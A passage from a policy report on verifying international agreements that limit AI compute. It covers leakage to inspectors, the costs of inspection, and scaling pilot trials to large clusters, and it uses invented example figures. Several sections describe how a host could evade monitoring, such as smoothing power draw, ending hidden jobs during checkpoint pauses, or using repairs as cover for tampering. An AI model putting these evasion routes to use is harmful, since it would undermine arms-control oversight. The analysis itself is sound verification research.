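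Customer data can leak through a signal that looks harmless. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which parts, called experts, handle each token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a program to reconstruct text from a list of the chosen experts. The program recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding random errors to the list made the reconstruction less accurate but didn't prevent it.

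These results also show how the measures differ. The router's choices could carry at most 363 bits per token, and an estimate based on the choices it made lowered that limit to 206 bits. Identifying a token takes less than 18 bits, because the model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. Both limits are therefore high enough for all of the text to leak, but only the reconstruction test shows that most of it does.

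Nuriyev and Kulp started with a perfect list of the router's choices. A verifier with a power meter would first have to infer those choices from the meter's readings, and they didn't test that step. They cite earlier researchers who inferred such choices from a chip's built-in performance counters, so a trial that reads these counters should include planted conversations.

### Letting only the answer through

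Information barriers, like the one with red and green lights in the UK–Norway exercises, reduce leakage by passing on only an agreed answer. In AI verification, the closest equivalent is a sealed computer room like Cankaya's. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verifier relies on the room to produce an accurate answer in the agreed format, and the host relies on it to release nothing else.

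Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to achieve the same result mathematically, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that the verifier still learns whatever the claim itself reveals. If the claim is that a site used 2.9 million accelerator-days on a declared run, even a perfect proof reveals something about the site's capacity.

A barrier also can't stop a verifier from asking too many questions. The parties should fix the list of questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them. If the answer is "compliant" on 99% of days, a year of daily verdicts carries about 30 bits of information on average. A verifier who could ask a different yes-or-no question each day could learn up to 365 bits.

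Leakage may be greatest after a false alarm, when an honest host has to explain why the check failed, perhaps by opening logs or racks that the barrier was supposed to protect. A barrier that raises many false alarms may therefore protect very little, so a trial should measure leakage during false alarms as well as routine checks.

#### Can the host check what the inspectors kept?

Daley argues that a promise to ignore sensitive information isn't enough. He wants monitoring to have a property he calls filterability. The compliance answer must be separable from everything else the monitoring picks up, and the host must be able to verify what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He also wants limits on how long the verifier keeps data.

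Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the technical body would not filter or withhold information from the United States. The benefit is that a government that sees all the data can draw its own conclusions. The draft cites confidentiality rules and criminal penalties for staff who leak. These may keep the information from outsiders, but they don't protect a host that mainly fears the other government seeing it.

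Filterability is probably easiest to achieve before the data leave the building. The host can inspect a sealed recorder, watch the verifier extract the answer and confirm that the rest is erased. Once a copy is in another country, the host can't prove that nobody made a second one.

Organisers could use seeded violations to test the host's checks. They would tell some inspectors to keep a forbidden recording, hide extra data in an answer or skip an erasure, then count how often the host noticed. If the host caught 12 out of 40 attempts, it would have little reason to trust its audit. Organisers should also check what the audit reveals to the host about the verifier's methods, because knowing exactly which data the verifier keeps could help the host cheat.

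Daley calls it conjecture that anyone can achieve filterability against a hostile state. He mentions recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a whole inspection system. Arrangements inside the data center also cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

### Small leaks add up

Repeated inspections increase the verifier's chance of finding a secret in the same way that they increase its chance of finding a violation. If each inspection has a 2% chance of exposing a particular secret, the chance that it has been exposed is 22% after 12 inspections and 70% after 60.

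A small trial that finds no leaks can't rule out a substantial risk of leakage. Suppose analysts study 20 separate inspections with one planted secret each and recover none. The true recovery rate could still be as high as 14% per inspection, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of exposing at least one secret over 12 inspections is 84%.

Recordings can reveal information when combined, even if each one looks like pure noise. Averaging 100 recordings of the same activity reduces random noise tenfold, so a faint pattern may become visible. Horvath and colleagues needed about 100,000 recordings on average to recover a weight, while an earlier method had needed millions. In one example, combining several moments from each recording cut the number to about 10,000.

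That improvement came from better analysis. A verifier that stores data today can therefore learn more from them in five years without visiting the site again. It can also combine the data with other sources, such as satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and shipping records. Daley gives the example of routine compliance reports that together show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

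Organisers can measure both effects. They can give the analysts data from one inspection, then ten, then 100, and record how many planted secrets the analysts recover each time. They can repeat the test with public information added. They can also keep a sealed copy of the data and let a new team try a year later, which is safe as long as all the secrets in it are fake.

Some secrets lose their value quickly. A stolen model may be out of date in two years, and a host can make a leaked password useless in minutes by changing it. But a patient's medical questions stay sensitive for life, and the location of an intelligence agency's computers may be sensitive for decades. The agreement should set different time limits for storing different kinds of data.

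### Plotting detection against leakage

A trial's results are most useful when organisers measure both detection and leakage at several levels of access. FT-34 did this for warheads by counting the fakes that inspectors spotted and the classified items they could see. An AI trial could measure leakage by the share of planted secrets that analysts recovered, instead of counting visible items.

The verifier's access could widen in stages, from the site's power meter to the host's logs and code. Kimpson and colleagues describe similar stages for power readings. At the lowest level, the verifier knows only the total power and the number format of the declared work. At higher levels, it reruns declared jobs to learn how much energy they should use. Each stage leaves less room for hidden computation but requires the host to reveal more information.

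In the invented results below, the organisers planted 60 violations and 60 secrets at each level, and set the alarms to give the same false-alarm rate throughout. Each secret had ten equally likely values, so analysts with no data would guess about six correctly. The last column corrects for guessing by subtracting six from the number of secrets the analysts recovered, then dividing by the other 54.

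| Access | Violations found | Secrets recovered | Leakage above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the whole site | 24 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 6% |
| Slow power readings from each chip | 45 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 11% |
| Fast power readings from each chip | 47 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 44% |
| Network hashes and reruns in a sealed room | 55 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 7% |
| Open access to logs and code | 57 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 83% |

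Each level can be plotted as a point on a graph, with leakage on the horizontal axis and detection on the vertical axis. The sealed room is better than both kinds of chip readings because it finds more violations and leaks less. Opening the logs finds two more violations than the sealed room, a difference that could easily be luck, and leaks 41 more secrets.

In this example, moving from slow to fast readings also adds too little accuracy to justify the extra leakage. Something similar may be true in practice, since Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they used slower readings. Slower readings probably also leak less about a model's design. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't measure that, but a pilot could easily do so by giving analysts the same recordings at several speeds.

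Privacy can sometimes be improved without weakening detection. *CredLeakBench* (2026) offers a comparison from another field. It measures how often AI agents give away passwords and how often they complete their tasks. Getting agents to verify a website's domain reduced leaks and increased completed tasks for five of seven models. A different policy reduced one model's leaks by 10.5 percentage points but also reduced its completed tasks by 56.3 points. Organisers should look for protections that reduce leaks without weakening detection before they ask the parties to accept a worse detector.

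They should also draw a separate curve for each kind of secret. An average over all 60 secrets would give equal weight to a customer's password and the location of a military project, and it could hide that analysts recovered every secret of one kind. A company might accept the sealed room because no weights leaked, while its government might reject it because analysts identified four of the dummy military jobs.

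## What does verification cost the host and the inspectors?

Verification takes staff time, equipment and computation. At a large AI site, the computation will probably cost far more than the inspectors, because the host can lose a lot of money if a training run on tens of thousands of accelerators has to stop or slow down. Having a few visitors walk through the building costs the host little.

### An account for one site and one year

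Organisers should record costs per facility and per year, so that negotiators can compare a two-month pilot with a permanent regime. They should log staff time in days and computation in accelerator-hours, and convert both to money only at the end, because chip prices change quickly.

| Item | What a pilot can observe | What the organisers must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Price of the pilot's devices and the hours spent fitting them | Price for a whole site, and how long the devices last |
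| Inspector days | Travel, time on site, analysis and reports | Recruiting and training a permanent staff |
| Escort and preparation days | Hours that host staff log for each visit | The effort of staying ready between visits |
| Downtime | Accelerators left idle by a visit | Losses on a full-size run, if the pilot uses spare racks |
| Lost computation | Slowdown from required settings, and time spent on reruns and proofs | The same losses on larger models |
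| Security review | Days spent vetting people, devices and outgoing data | How much faster later reviews become |
| Replacement | Devices that break during the pilot | Failures over several years, and chips the parties can't trust |

Replacing chips could become the largest cost. Baker and colleagues warn that verification based on features inside the chips may require replacing insecure chips. If a new accelerator cost $30,000, replacing all 100,000 at the invented site would cost $3 billion. Some external devices could be fitted to existing chips, which is a strong reason to try them first.

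The account leaves out leaked secrets, because nobody could put a defensible price on them.

### How much work do existing inspections take?

The IAEA's inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 locations, averaging about 11 days per location. The time per location varies widely, since the IAEA checks separated plutonium far more often than low-enriched uranium.

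Much of the monitoring between visits relies on cameras and seals. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). That is about eight seals for every field activity, so even a regime that relies on equipment needs people to check it on site.

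Keeping inspectors permanently at a site takes much more labour than sending them on periodic visits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses this as its example of two rivals inspecting each other. Thirty resident inspectors amount to about 11,000 inspector-days a year at one factory, not far below the IAEA's worldwide total.

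#### The host's side of a visit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) planned 200 inspections of chemical plants in 2024, down from the usual 241. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits inspections to 24 hours for most kinds of plant and 96 hours for plants that handle certain more dangerous chemicals.

The plant's own work starts before the inspectors arrive. India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, NACWC, sends escort officers ahead to prepare the plant and its opening briefing. An inspectorate's accounts don't cover this work. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), for example, cover the organisation's own funds, not what companies and governments spend on receiving inspectors. A trial therefore needs the host to keep separate accounts.

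New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty that entered into force in 2011, shows that a host must also prepare for visits that never happen. Each side could make 18 visits a year, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors on a Type One visit could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, though the host could cover them.

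F. E. Warren Air Force Base, an American missile base, had to be ready for inspection all year because Russian inspectors could choose a different base for each visit. They had to visit about every three weeks to use their quota. A trial with a fixed timetable would not capture the effort of staying ready. Organisers could instead put the host on call for three months, visit twice without warning, and log staff time for the whole period.

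The treaty also brought steady paperwork, because the two sides had to notify each other of events such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the first year each side used all 18 of its visits and they exchanged 1,800 notifications, which works out to 50 per visit.

New START's designers reduced the number of visits to 18 a year, from the 28 allowed under START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each Type One visit combined two checks that had previously needed separate inspections. Ten double visits and eight single ones therefore covered as much as 28 separate inspections. An AI pilot could likewise test whether inspectors can count chips, calibrate meters and examine servers during the same visit.

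### Who inspects, and for what pay?

The choice of inspectors affects how the costs grow as more states join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They distinguish three models:

- In party-on-party inspection, the states inspect each other.
- In agreement-established inspection, the treaty creates a new organisation to do it.
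- In delegated inspection, the parties use the inspectors of an existing organisation.

Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 5% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47% of the time. One reason for the difference is that mutual inspection becomes much harder to organise as more states take part. If 20 states each inspected the other 19, they would have to organise 380 inspecting relationships, whereas a single inspectorate would have 20.

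Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new AI inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and sends people to investigate anomalies, with some routine visits to the most important sites. Their figures describe what states chose, but don't show that those choices were cheaper or caught more violations. Two rivals running a first pilot would probably start by inspecting each other anyway.

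Recruitment may be harder than in nuclear or chemical inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these ranges, but the gap is large enough to matter even if they are somewhat off. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service. Under the same rule, an inspectorate of 100 people would have to replace at least 14 a year on average, and many of those leaving would know what AI companies want to learn about inspections.

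A pilot staffed by engineers on loan from AI companies would not show whether an inspectorate could afford to hire people capable of the work. The organisers should record what the borrowed engineers normally earn and test whether people an inspectorate could afford to hire do equally well.

### What does an hour's stop cost?

The price of renting an accelerator gives a rough value for an hour of lost computation. An H100 has about the peak speed assumed for the invented site. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index on 16 October 2026. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. The B300 is a newer and much faster Nvidia chip. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a later price for it of $7.19 an hour, down from $7.72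 at the end of October.

| Basis for the price | Per accelerator-hour | 100,000 accelerators for an hour | For a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $274,000 | $6.6 million |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $353,000 | $8.5 million |
| B300, rental index | $7.19 | $719,000 | $17.3 million |

At the lowest of these prices, a year of the invented site's computation is worth about $2.4 billion. An engineer paid $3 million a year would cost as much as 11 hours of it. Better inspectors would cost far less than the computation is worth, so the pay gap is mainly a problem for public pay scales.

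Rental prices are only a guide to what a stop costs the host. They include the provider's profit and electricity, some of which a host saves when its chips are idle. A developer racing to finish a model might value an hour at much more. Prices also change a lot. The B300 rented for $4.55 an hour a year earlier, so the cost of the same stop would have risen 58% without any change in the inspection.

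#### Stopping a synchronised run

In a typical large training run, each accelerator works on part of the data, and they all combine their results before starting the next step. If inspectors switch off one server, the other accelerators have to wait. The host may then have to restart the run from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeat any work done since. If N accelerators are in the run, the loss in accelerator-hours is

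N × (time since the last checkpoint + length of the stop + time to restart)

Suppose 50,000 accelerators, half of the invented site, are training one model, and the run saves a checkpoint every hour. If inspectors stop the run at a random moment, the host loses on average the 30 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint. Examining one server takes another 30 minutes, and restarting the run takes 20. Losing 80 minutes on 50,000 accelerators comes to about 67,000 accelerator-hours, worth $183,000. The examination itself takes up only four accelerator-hours on the server's own eight accelerators, worth $11.

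The host can avoid most of this loss by saving a checkpoint before the stop and replacing the server with a spare. It then pays only for the 20-minute restart, about $46,000. Some training software can also continue with fewer servers.

Examining several servers during one stop saves even more. Stopping the run separately for each of the 59 random checks needed to find hidden training on a twentieth of the site would cost $10.8 million. If the host instead saved a checkpoint, swapped out 59 servers at once and restarted, the inspectors could examine the removed servers one after another over 30 hours. The restart and the idle servers would together cost about $85,000.

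However, pausing to save a checkpoint warns the host. The inspectors should name the servers only after the host has saved the checkpoint, but the host could still use the minutes spent saving it to end a hidden job on every server. Combining the checks therefore works best when the evidence stays on the chip, as in Shavit's scheme.

Inference is easier to interrupt than training because inference pods work separately. Stopping a pod of 250 accelerators for an hour costs $685, and customers may not notice if other pods have spare capacity. If a pilot stops only inference pods or spare racks, its organisers will learn almost nothing about the cost of interrupting training. They should stop at least one real synchronised training run, and time the checkpoint, the stop and the restart separately.

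### Paying for a sample

The computation needed for cryptographic proofs depends on how many the verifier requests. FlashProve reports a range of overheads, and a figure near the lower end is 72 times the computation of processing the prompt. If each proof takes that much, proving a random share q of the replies adds 72q times the computation of processing all the prompts.

The verifier can choose q based on the size of the violation it wants to find. The number of proofs it needs for a 95% chance of catching at least one false reply is about three divided by the share of replies that are false. The table assumes that the hypothetical site sends 100,000 replies a second, or 8.6 billion a day, and that a proof always exposes a false reply.

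| Replies proved | Extra prompt-processing computation | Smallest share of false replies found in a day, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 72% | One in 29 million |
| One in 1,000 | 7.2% | One in 2.9 million |
| One in 100,000 | 0.07% | One in 29,000 |

Proving one reply in 100,000 would occupy about nine H100s at FlashProve's reported speed and cost roughly $220,000 a year. A smaller site would have to prove a larger share of its replies to reach the same standard, because the number of proofs needed depends on the violation, not the traffic.

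The host doesn't know in advance which training steps the verifier will sample, so it has to run all of them with settings that allow an exact rerun. If those settings slowed the whole invented site by the 1.6–8.2% that Peigné and colleagues measured in their small test, the site would lose computation worth $38–197 million a year, however few steps the verifier checked.

This makes the slowdown the most important cost to measure precisely. Organisers could alternate between hours with the settings on and hours with them off, using the same chips and model. If speed normally varies by 2% from one hour to the next, they would need about 120 hours of each to estimate the slowdown to within half a percentage point. At the invented site, that half point is worth $12 million a year.

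### Separating the pilot's costs from the running costs

The following account uses invented staffing and equipment costs, a 2% slowdown, and proofs of one reply in 100,000.

| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | $20 million, spread over five years | $4.0 million |
| Inspector days | 200 at $5,000 | $1.0 million |
| Escort and preparation days | 600 at $1,000 | $0.6 million |
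| Downtime | Six stops at $183,000 | $1.1 million |
| Lost computation | Slowdown and proofs | $48.2 million |
| Security review | 400 staff days at $1,000 | $0.4 million |
| Replacement | A tenth of the equipment | $2.0 million |
| Total | | $57.3 million |

The total cost is 2.4% of the value of the site's computation, mostly from the slowdown. Doubling the number of inspectors would barely change that total.

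The cost of a pilot would include designing the devices, negotiating access, staging violations and paying an opposing team, most of which a permanent regime would not repeat at every site. FT-34, the 1967 warhead test, took 43 person-years for 720 judgments about whether a weapon was real. That is about 13 working days per judgment, although an inspection took a team only 25 minutes on average. Dividing the cost of a trial by its number of inspections would therefore greatly overestimate the cost of routine inspections.

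Organisers can separate one-time costs from recurring ones by marking each expense when they pay it. They can also track how total spending grows with the number of visits. If four visits bring the total to $6 million and ten bring it to $7.2 million, each extra visit costs $200,000 and the fixed cost is $5.2 million. Organisers should count the first visits separately, because the host and the inspectors will both get faster with practice.

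Some running costs won't appear in a short pilot. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an inspectorate would have to keep revising its procedures. It would also have to retest its instruments on each new generation of chips. Costs may fall as trust grows, since the IAEA has been able to reduce inspections in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but rivals shouldn't count on similar savings at the start of an AI agreement.

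### Would the host put up with it?

A host that finds inspections too burdensome may delay them, refuse access or press its government to leave the agreement. A cheating host can make the same complaints to keep inspectors away from a hidden run. As Baker and colleagues note, an agreement can make refusal a violation, and the other parties can presume that a host that refuses is hiding something. That presumption is fairer if the agreement limits what inspectors may ask for.

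New START limits inspections with a quota. For AI, a cap on lost accelerator-hours might work better than a cap on visits, because stopping a workload once at a bad time can disrupt the host more than a dozen walks through the building. But a host that knows the allowance has run out could safely begin a violation, so the verifier should keep part of it in reserve until the end of the year. Hours lost to investigating large unresolved alarms should probably not count towards the cap.

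Supporters of verification can reply that the alternative may be to halt large-scale computation. Closing the invented site for a year would waste computation worth $2.4 billion, about 42 times the estimated cost of verification. Even if verification cost ten times the estimate, closing the site would cost about four times as much as keeping it open under inspection.

This is a good argument if the parties have already decided not to tolerate unverified computing. It is weaker against a government that is thinking of leaving, because that government can compare inspections with having no agreement. By leaving, it would save the $57 million and could train whatever it liked, but it would also lose the other side's restraint. The value of that restraint depends on how dangerous the government thinks an unrestricted rival would be, which no cost account can measure.

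The cost may also fall on someone who has no say in that decision. If a private company owns the site, its work slows down while the government gets the assurance. The government could reimburse lost accelerator-hours at a published rental price. The company would then have less reason to resist inspections, but it would have a reason to exaggerate its losses. Stops and slowdowns measured during the pilot could be used to set a standard rate, so the government wouldn't have to rely on the company's invoices.

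## Which results carry over from a pilot to a frontier-scale cluster?

A per-chip rate from a pilot can carry over to a much larger site if the chips and their workloads are similar. Organisers have to scale totals, such as the number of false alarms, in proportion to the number of chips. Results that depend on a building's power system are the least likely to carry over, because a small pilot may lack the equipment that affects them.

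### The size gap

Researchers have tried to recognise training on very few chips. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp each measured a single H200, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded up to 64 H100s, but they were studying electricity demand, not verification.

In one of Vercellino and colleagues' tests, the 64 H100s drew up to about 48 kW, roughly 1/20,000 of the power capacity for computing hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks that site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

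In Epoch AI's data, the latest observed record for computing power is from late May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s. The best public power measurements from a site of even roughly this size also come from Meta. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

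| Experiment or site | Accelerators | How many times larger the record site is |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson; Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 760,000 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 8 | 95,000 |
| Vercellino and colleagues | 64 | 12,000 |
| Invented site | 100,000 | 8 |
| Ardestani and colleagues | 83,000, each worth about 2.4 H100s | 4 |

The size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would grow sixteenfold during a 28-month programme of trials. But the largest training runs may use only part of such a site, since one data center can run many jobs at once.

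### What grows with the site

The table uses the sampling formula and the tolerable false-alarm rate from earlier, one alarm for every 10,000 days that a chip runs. It also assumes one repair per accelerator every five years and four bytes for each counter reading. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| Quantity | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks to find a hidden 5%, with 95% probability | 59 | 59 | 59 |
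| Random checks to find 5,000 hidden accelerators | 5 | 59 | 598 |
| False alarms a day | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Repairs a day | 5 | 55 | 548 |
| Data a day from nine built-in counters, read once a second | 31 GB | 311 GB | 3,110 GB |
| Data a day from a fast probe on every chip | 13 petabytes | 130 petabytes | 1,296 petabytes |

For an agreement with a fixed compute threshold, the row for 5,000 hidden accelerators matters more than the row for a hidden 5%, because 5,000 accelerators take the same time to reach the threshold at any site. At a site with a million accelerators, they are half a percent of the total, so inspectors need ten times as many checks as at the invented site, though the work per chip stays about the same.

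A small pilot can easily miss problems that would be routine at a large site. At the assumed false-alarm rate, a month-long pilot on 100 accelerators has a 74% chance of producing no false alarms, while the hypothetical large site would average ten a day.

Repairs are a bigger worry because they give people a reason to open servers and interrupt monitoring. In a pilot with eight accelerators, a repair would happen about once every seven months, and everyone would notice it. At the invented site, tampering with 5,000 accelerators in servers of eight would mean opening 625 servers, about as many as technicians would open for ordinary repairs in 11 days. Organisers should stage repairs as often as a large site would have them, and make some of them pretexts for opening servers.

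The amount of data may determine which instruments the verifier can use. Built-in counters produce a manageable amount even at the largest sites. Fast probes would have to process their readings on the spot or take far fewer.

Installation may become cheaper per chip, because one meter can cover many chips. Meta's site would need 60 meters if each main switchboard had one, covering about 1,400 GPUs, but about 2,300 if every rack had its own. However, a small hidden job is harder to detect with a meter that covers more chips. Kimpson and colleagues detected every undisguised run they simulated, including runs that used only a fifth of the metered power, but they didn't test smaller shares. A run on 5,000 accelerators would stand out if it filled three or four switchboards, but much less if the host spread it over the whole site.

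### Does the signal survive in a whole hall?

The rhythm of training should be easier to detect in the power draw of a whole hall than in that of one chip. In a large run, the accelerators compute together and then pause together to exchange results. If 10,000 of them do this in step, the swing in power is 10,000 times as large as for one. Independent fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, which is 100 in this case. The swing would therefore be 100 times larger relative to the fluctuations than it is on one chip.

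A single chip is a poor guide to a cluster. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed the power draw of one A100 by only about 0.4%, because a lone chip has no other chips to wait for. The published measurements behind their simulation suggest that power draw drops by about 30% when many chips synchronise.

The measurements by Vercellino and colleagues are consistent with this. In both kinds of training they tested, the variation in power rose in proportion to the number of servers, up to 16. If the servers had fluctuated independently, 16 would have varied only four times as much as one. However, some of the variation came from slow changes, such as pauses to evaluate the model, so the result doesn't show that the faster rhythm grows at the same rate.

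Their results for a whole facility can't settle the question, because they come from a simulation with one-minute steps. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) simplifies further by multiplying the average power of an eight-GPU server by the number of servers, with some random noise. That is reasonable for planning a power supply, but it removes the pattern a verifier would look for.

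Ardestani and colleagues report that when most of a cluster at Meta's site works on one training job, the swings in power add up to a substantial swing for the whole data center. This result, from real hardware, is the strongest evidence that the signal remains detectable when the power draw of many machines is combined.

#### Smoothing the power

Large swings in power draw can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so Meta also built software that removes them by running useless calculations on the chips during pauses. Ardestani and colleagues say the software "completely mitigated" the pulses on a region-scale training cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested had an overhead of at least 28%.

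It isn't clear that smoothing a cluster's power draw would defeat a detector. Meta's engineers did it to protect the grid, and they didn't search the smoothed signal for a faint remaining rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues also filled in the pauses in their simulation, and their method still detected every run. A pilot could resolve this by applying the method to meter readings from a real cluster with the smoothing on and off.

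Power equipment can have a similar effect. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for racks that turns an 80% drop in a rack's power draw into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A verifier could place the meter between this equipment and the chips, but that wouldn't help against Meta's software, which smooths the chips' own power draw. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that operators use storage and smoothing to meet the grid's requirements, so using them is weak evidence that a host is cheating.

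#### Would the site's own meters do?

Meta's existing records would probably not show the rhythm in power use. The rack sensors average power over one second, and the site logs a reading every few seconds. According to Kimpson and colleagues, a meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection in their simulation fell to 32%, and with one reading every two seconds it was no better than chance. The rack sensors also consistently read too high, so a verifier would have to correct their readings before using them to estimate total computation.

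The verifier may also search for cycles of the wrong length. Kimpson and colleagues search for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) reports a measured training load with a main cycle of about 20 seconds. A search can cover slower cycles if it analyses longer stretches of data, but its designers have to know to look for them.

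Fluctuations in demand from honest work may not average out as much as the square-root rule suggests, either. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) points out that a facility's demand during inference depends on how its GPUs' busy and idle periods line up. If many GPUs respond to the same surge of requests, their fluctuations are not independent.

### What a small pilot may never meet

A few racks that a company has prepared for visitors differ from a working site in many ways:

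- **Mixed hardware.** Meta's halls combine GPU racks with storage, networking and cooling equipment, and the mix varies from one power line to the next. A site may also have several generations of accelerators, and classifiers can transfer poorly between chip types.
- **Many tenants.** If several customers share a building, the verifier has to work out whose job caused an alarm.
- **Custom networks.** Meta changed Nvidia's standard rack design to double the network bandwidth available to each GPU. A network tap that works on the standard design might not keep up.
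- **Power limits.** When part of Meta's power system nears its limit, software slows the GPUs connected to it. In one test, a surge lasting a minute left lower-priority jobs slowed for another six minutes. A detector might mistake this for a change of workload.
- **Restarts and slow parts.** One overheated chip or congested link can slow a whole training run for hours and change its rhythm.
- **Secret workloads.** A volunteer host will probably keep military or intelligence jobs off the racks it offers, so nobody practises checking a server whose work the host refuses to describe.
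- **Staff turnover.** The same trained people can run a two-month pilot from start to finish, but a permanent system also has to work when the escort started last week.

Organisers can reproduce some of these conditions cheaply, for instance by mixing chips or turning on power smoothing in a few racks, but they need a working site for the others.

### A ladder of trials

Since nobody will start with 100,000 accelerators, the organisers could scale up in steps and test at each one whether they can predict the results of the next. The table matches four sizes to Meta's layout and prices a month of computation at $2.74 per accelerator-hour, the H100 rental price used earlier.

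| Accelerators | Roughly equivalent to | What the trial can test for the first time | Computation for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server | Chips working in step | $16,000 |
| 100 | Three racks | Traffic and timing between racks | $197,000 |
| 1,000 | Most of one main switchboard | Shared power equipment and regular repairs | $2.0 million |
| 10,000 | Two or three halls | Many jobs and site-wide power management | $19.7 million |

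Only the largest trials resemble what an agreement would regulate. Baker and colleagues, for example, define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

Before each step, the organisers should record a prediction, with a range, for every important measure and give both parties a copy. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) already does part of this by fitting scaling laws to controlled power measurements and using them to estimate power and energy for set-ups nobody has measured.

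Suppose 100 accelerators produce 12 false alarms in a month. If the rate per chip stays the same, 1,000 accelerators should produce about 120, with a 95% range of about 50 to 190. The range is wide mostly because 12 alarms give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the larger trial produces 400, the rate per chip has changed, and multiplying by ten again to predict the result for 10,000 accelerators would be a mistake.

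#### Differences between sites

More tests at one site can't show how much sites differ. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of 400 seeded violations at a single site. The usual standard error is σ/√400, where σ is the variation between individual tests. Here σ is 40 percentage points, so the error is two points. But if true detection rates also vary between sites, with a standard deviation τ, the standard error for predicting the rate at a new site is

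√(τ² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn))

where m is the number of sites tested and n is the number of violations at each. If τ is eight points, the error is 11.5 points after 400 tests at one site, and 9.2 points after 100 tests at each of four sites. It can't fall below eight, however many tests the organisers run.

They also can't estimate τ from one site. It makes sense to repeat the cheap 100-accelerator trials at several sites, with different owners and equipment, before paying for a 10,000-accelerator trial.

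#### When to stop

The simplest rule would be to stop whenever a result falls outside its predicted range. With ten independent measures and 95% ranges, at least one result would fall outside its range by chance about 40% of the time, even if every prediction was sound. Using 99.5% ranges would reduce this to about 5%.

The organisers could then be required to stop scaling up if any result falls outside its 99.5% range. They could continue only after finding the cause, revising their predictions and passing a new trial of the same size at another site. This should apply to surprisingly good results too, because they also show that the organisers don't understand how the measure scales.

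A team could avoid failure by making its predictions vague. If it predicted a detection rate between 20% and 100%, almost any result would fit. The parties should therefore set a minimum acceptable value for each measure in advance, and pay for the next step only if the whole predicted range is better than that value.

#### Trying the method on existing data

The published power measurements allow a rough test of this approach. Extrapolating from one A100, and assuming that the rhythm's share of total power stays constant, would have predicted a 0.4% swing in a large cluster. The real swing is probably dozens of times larger. The prediction would have failed as soon as several chips worked together, which is a good reason to start with eight chips instead of one.

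A prediction based on Vercellino and colleagues' 16 servers would have been better. The proportional growth they measured correctly suggests large swings at Meta's site. But the prediction would have failed once Meta turned on its smoothing software, which the smaller tests didn't include. A ladder of tests can reveal such a failure only if one of its steps includes what the smaller tests lacked.

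#### What software testing can teach

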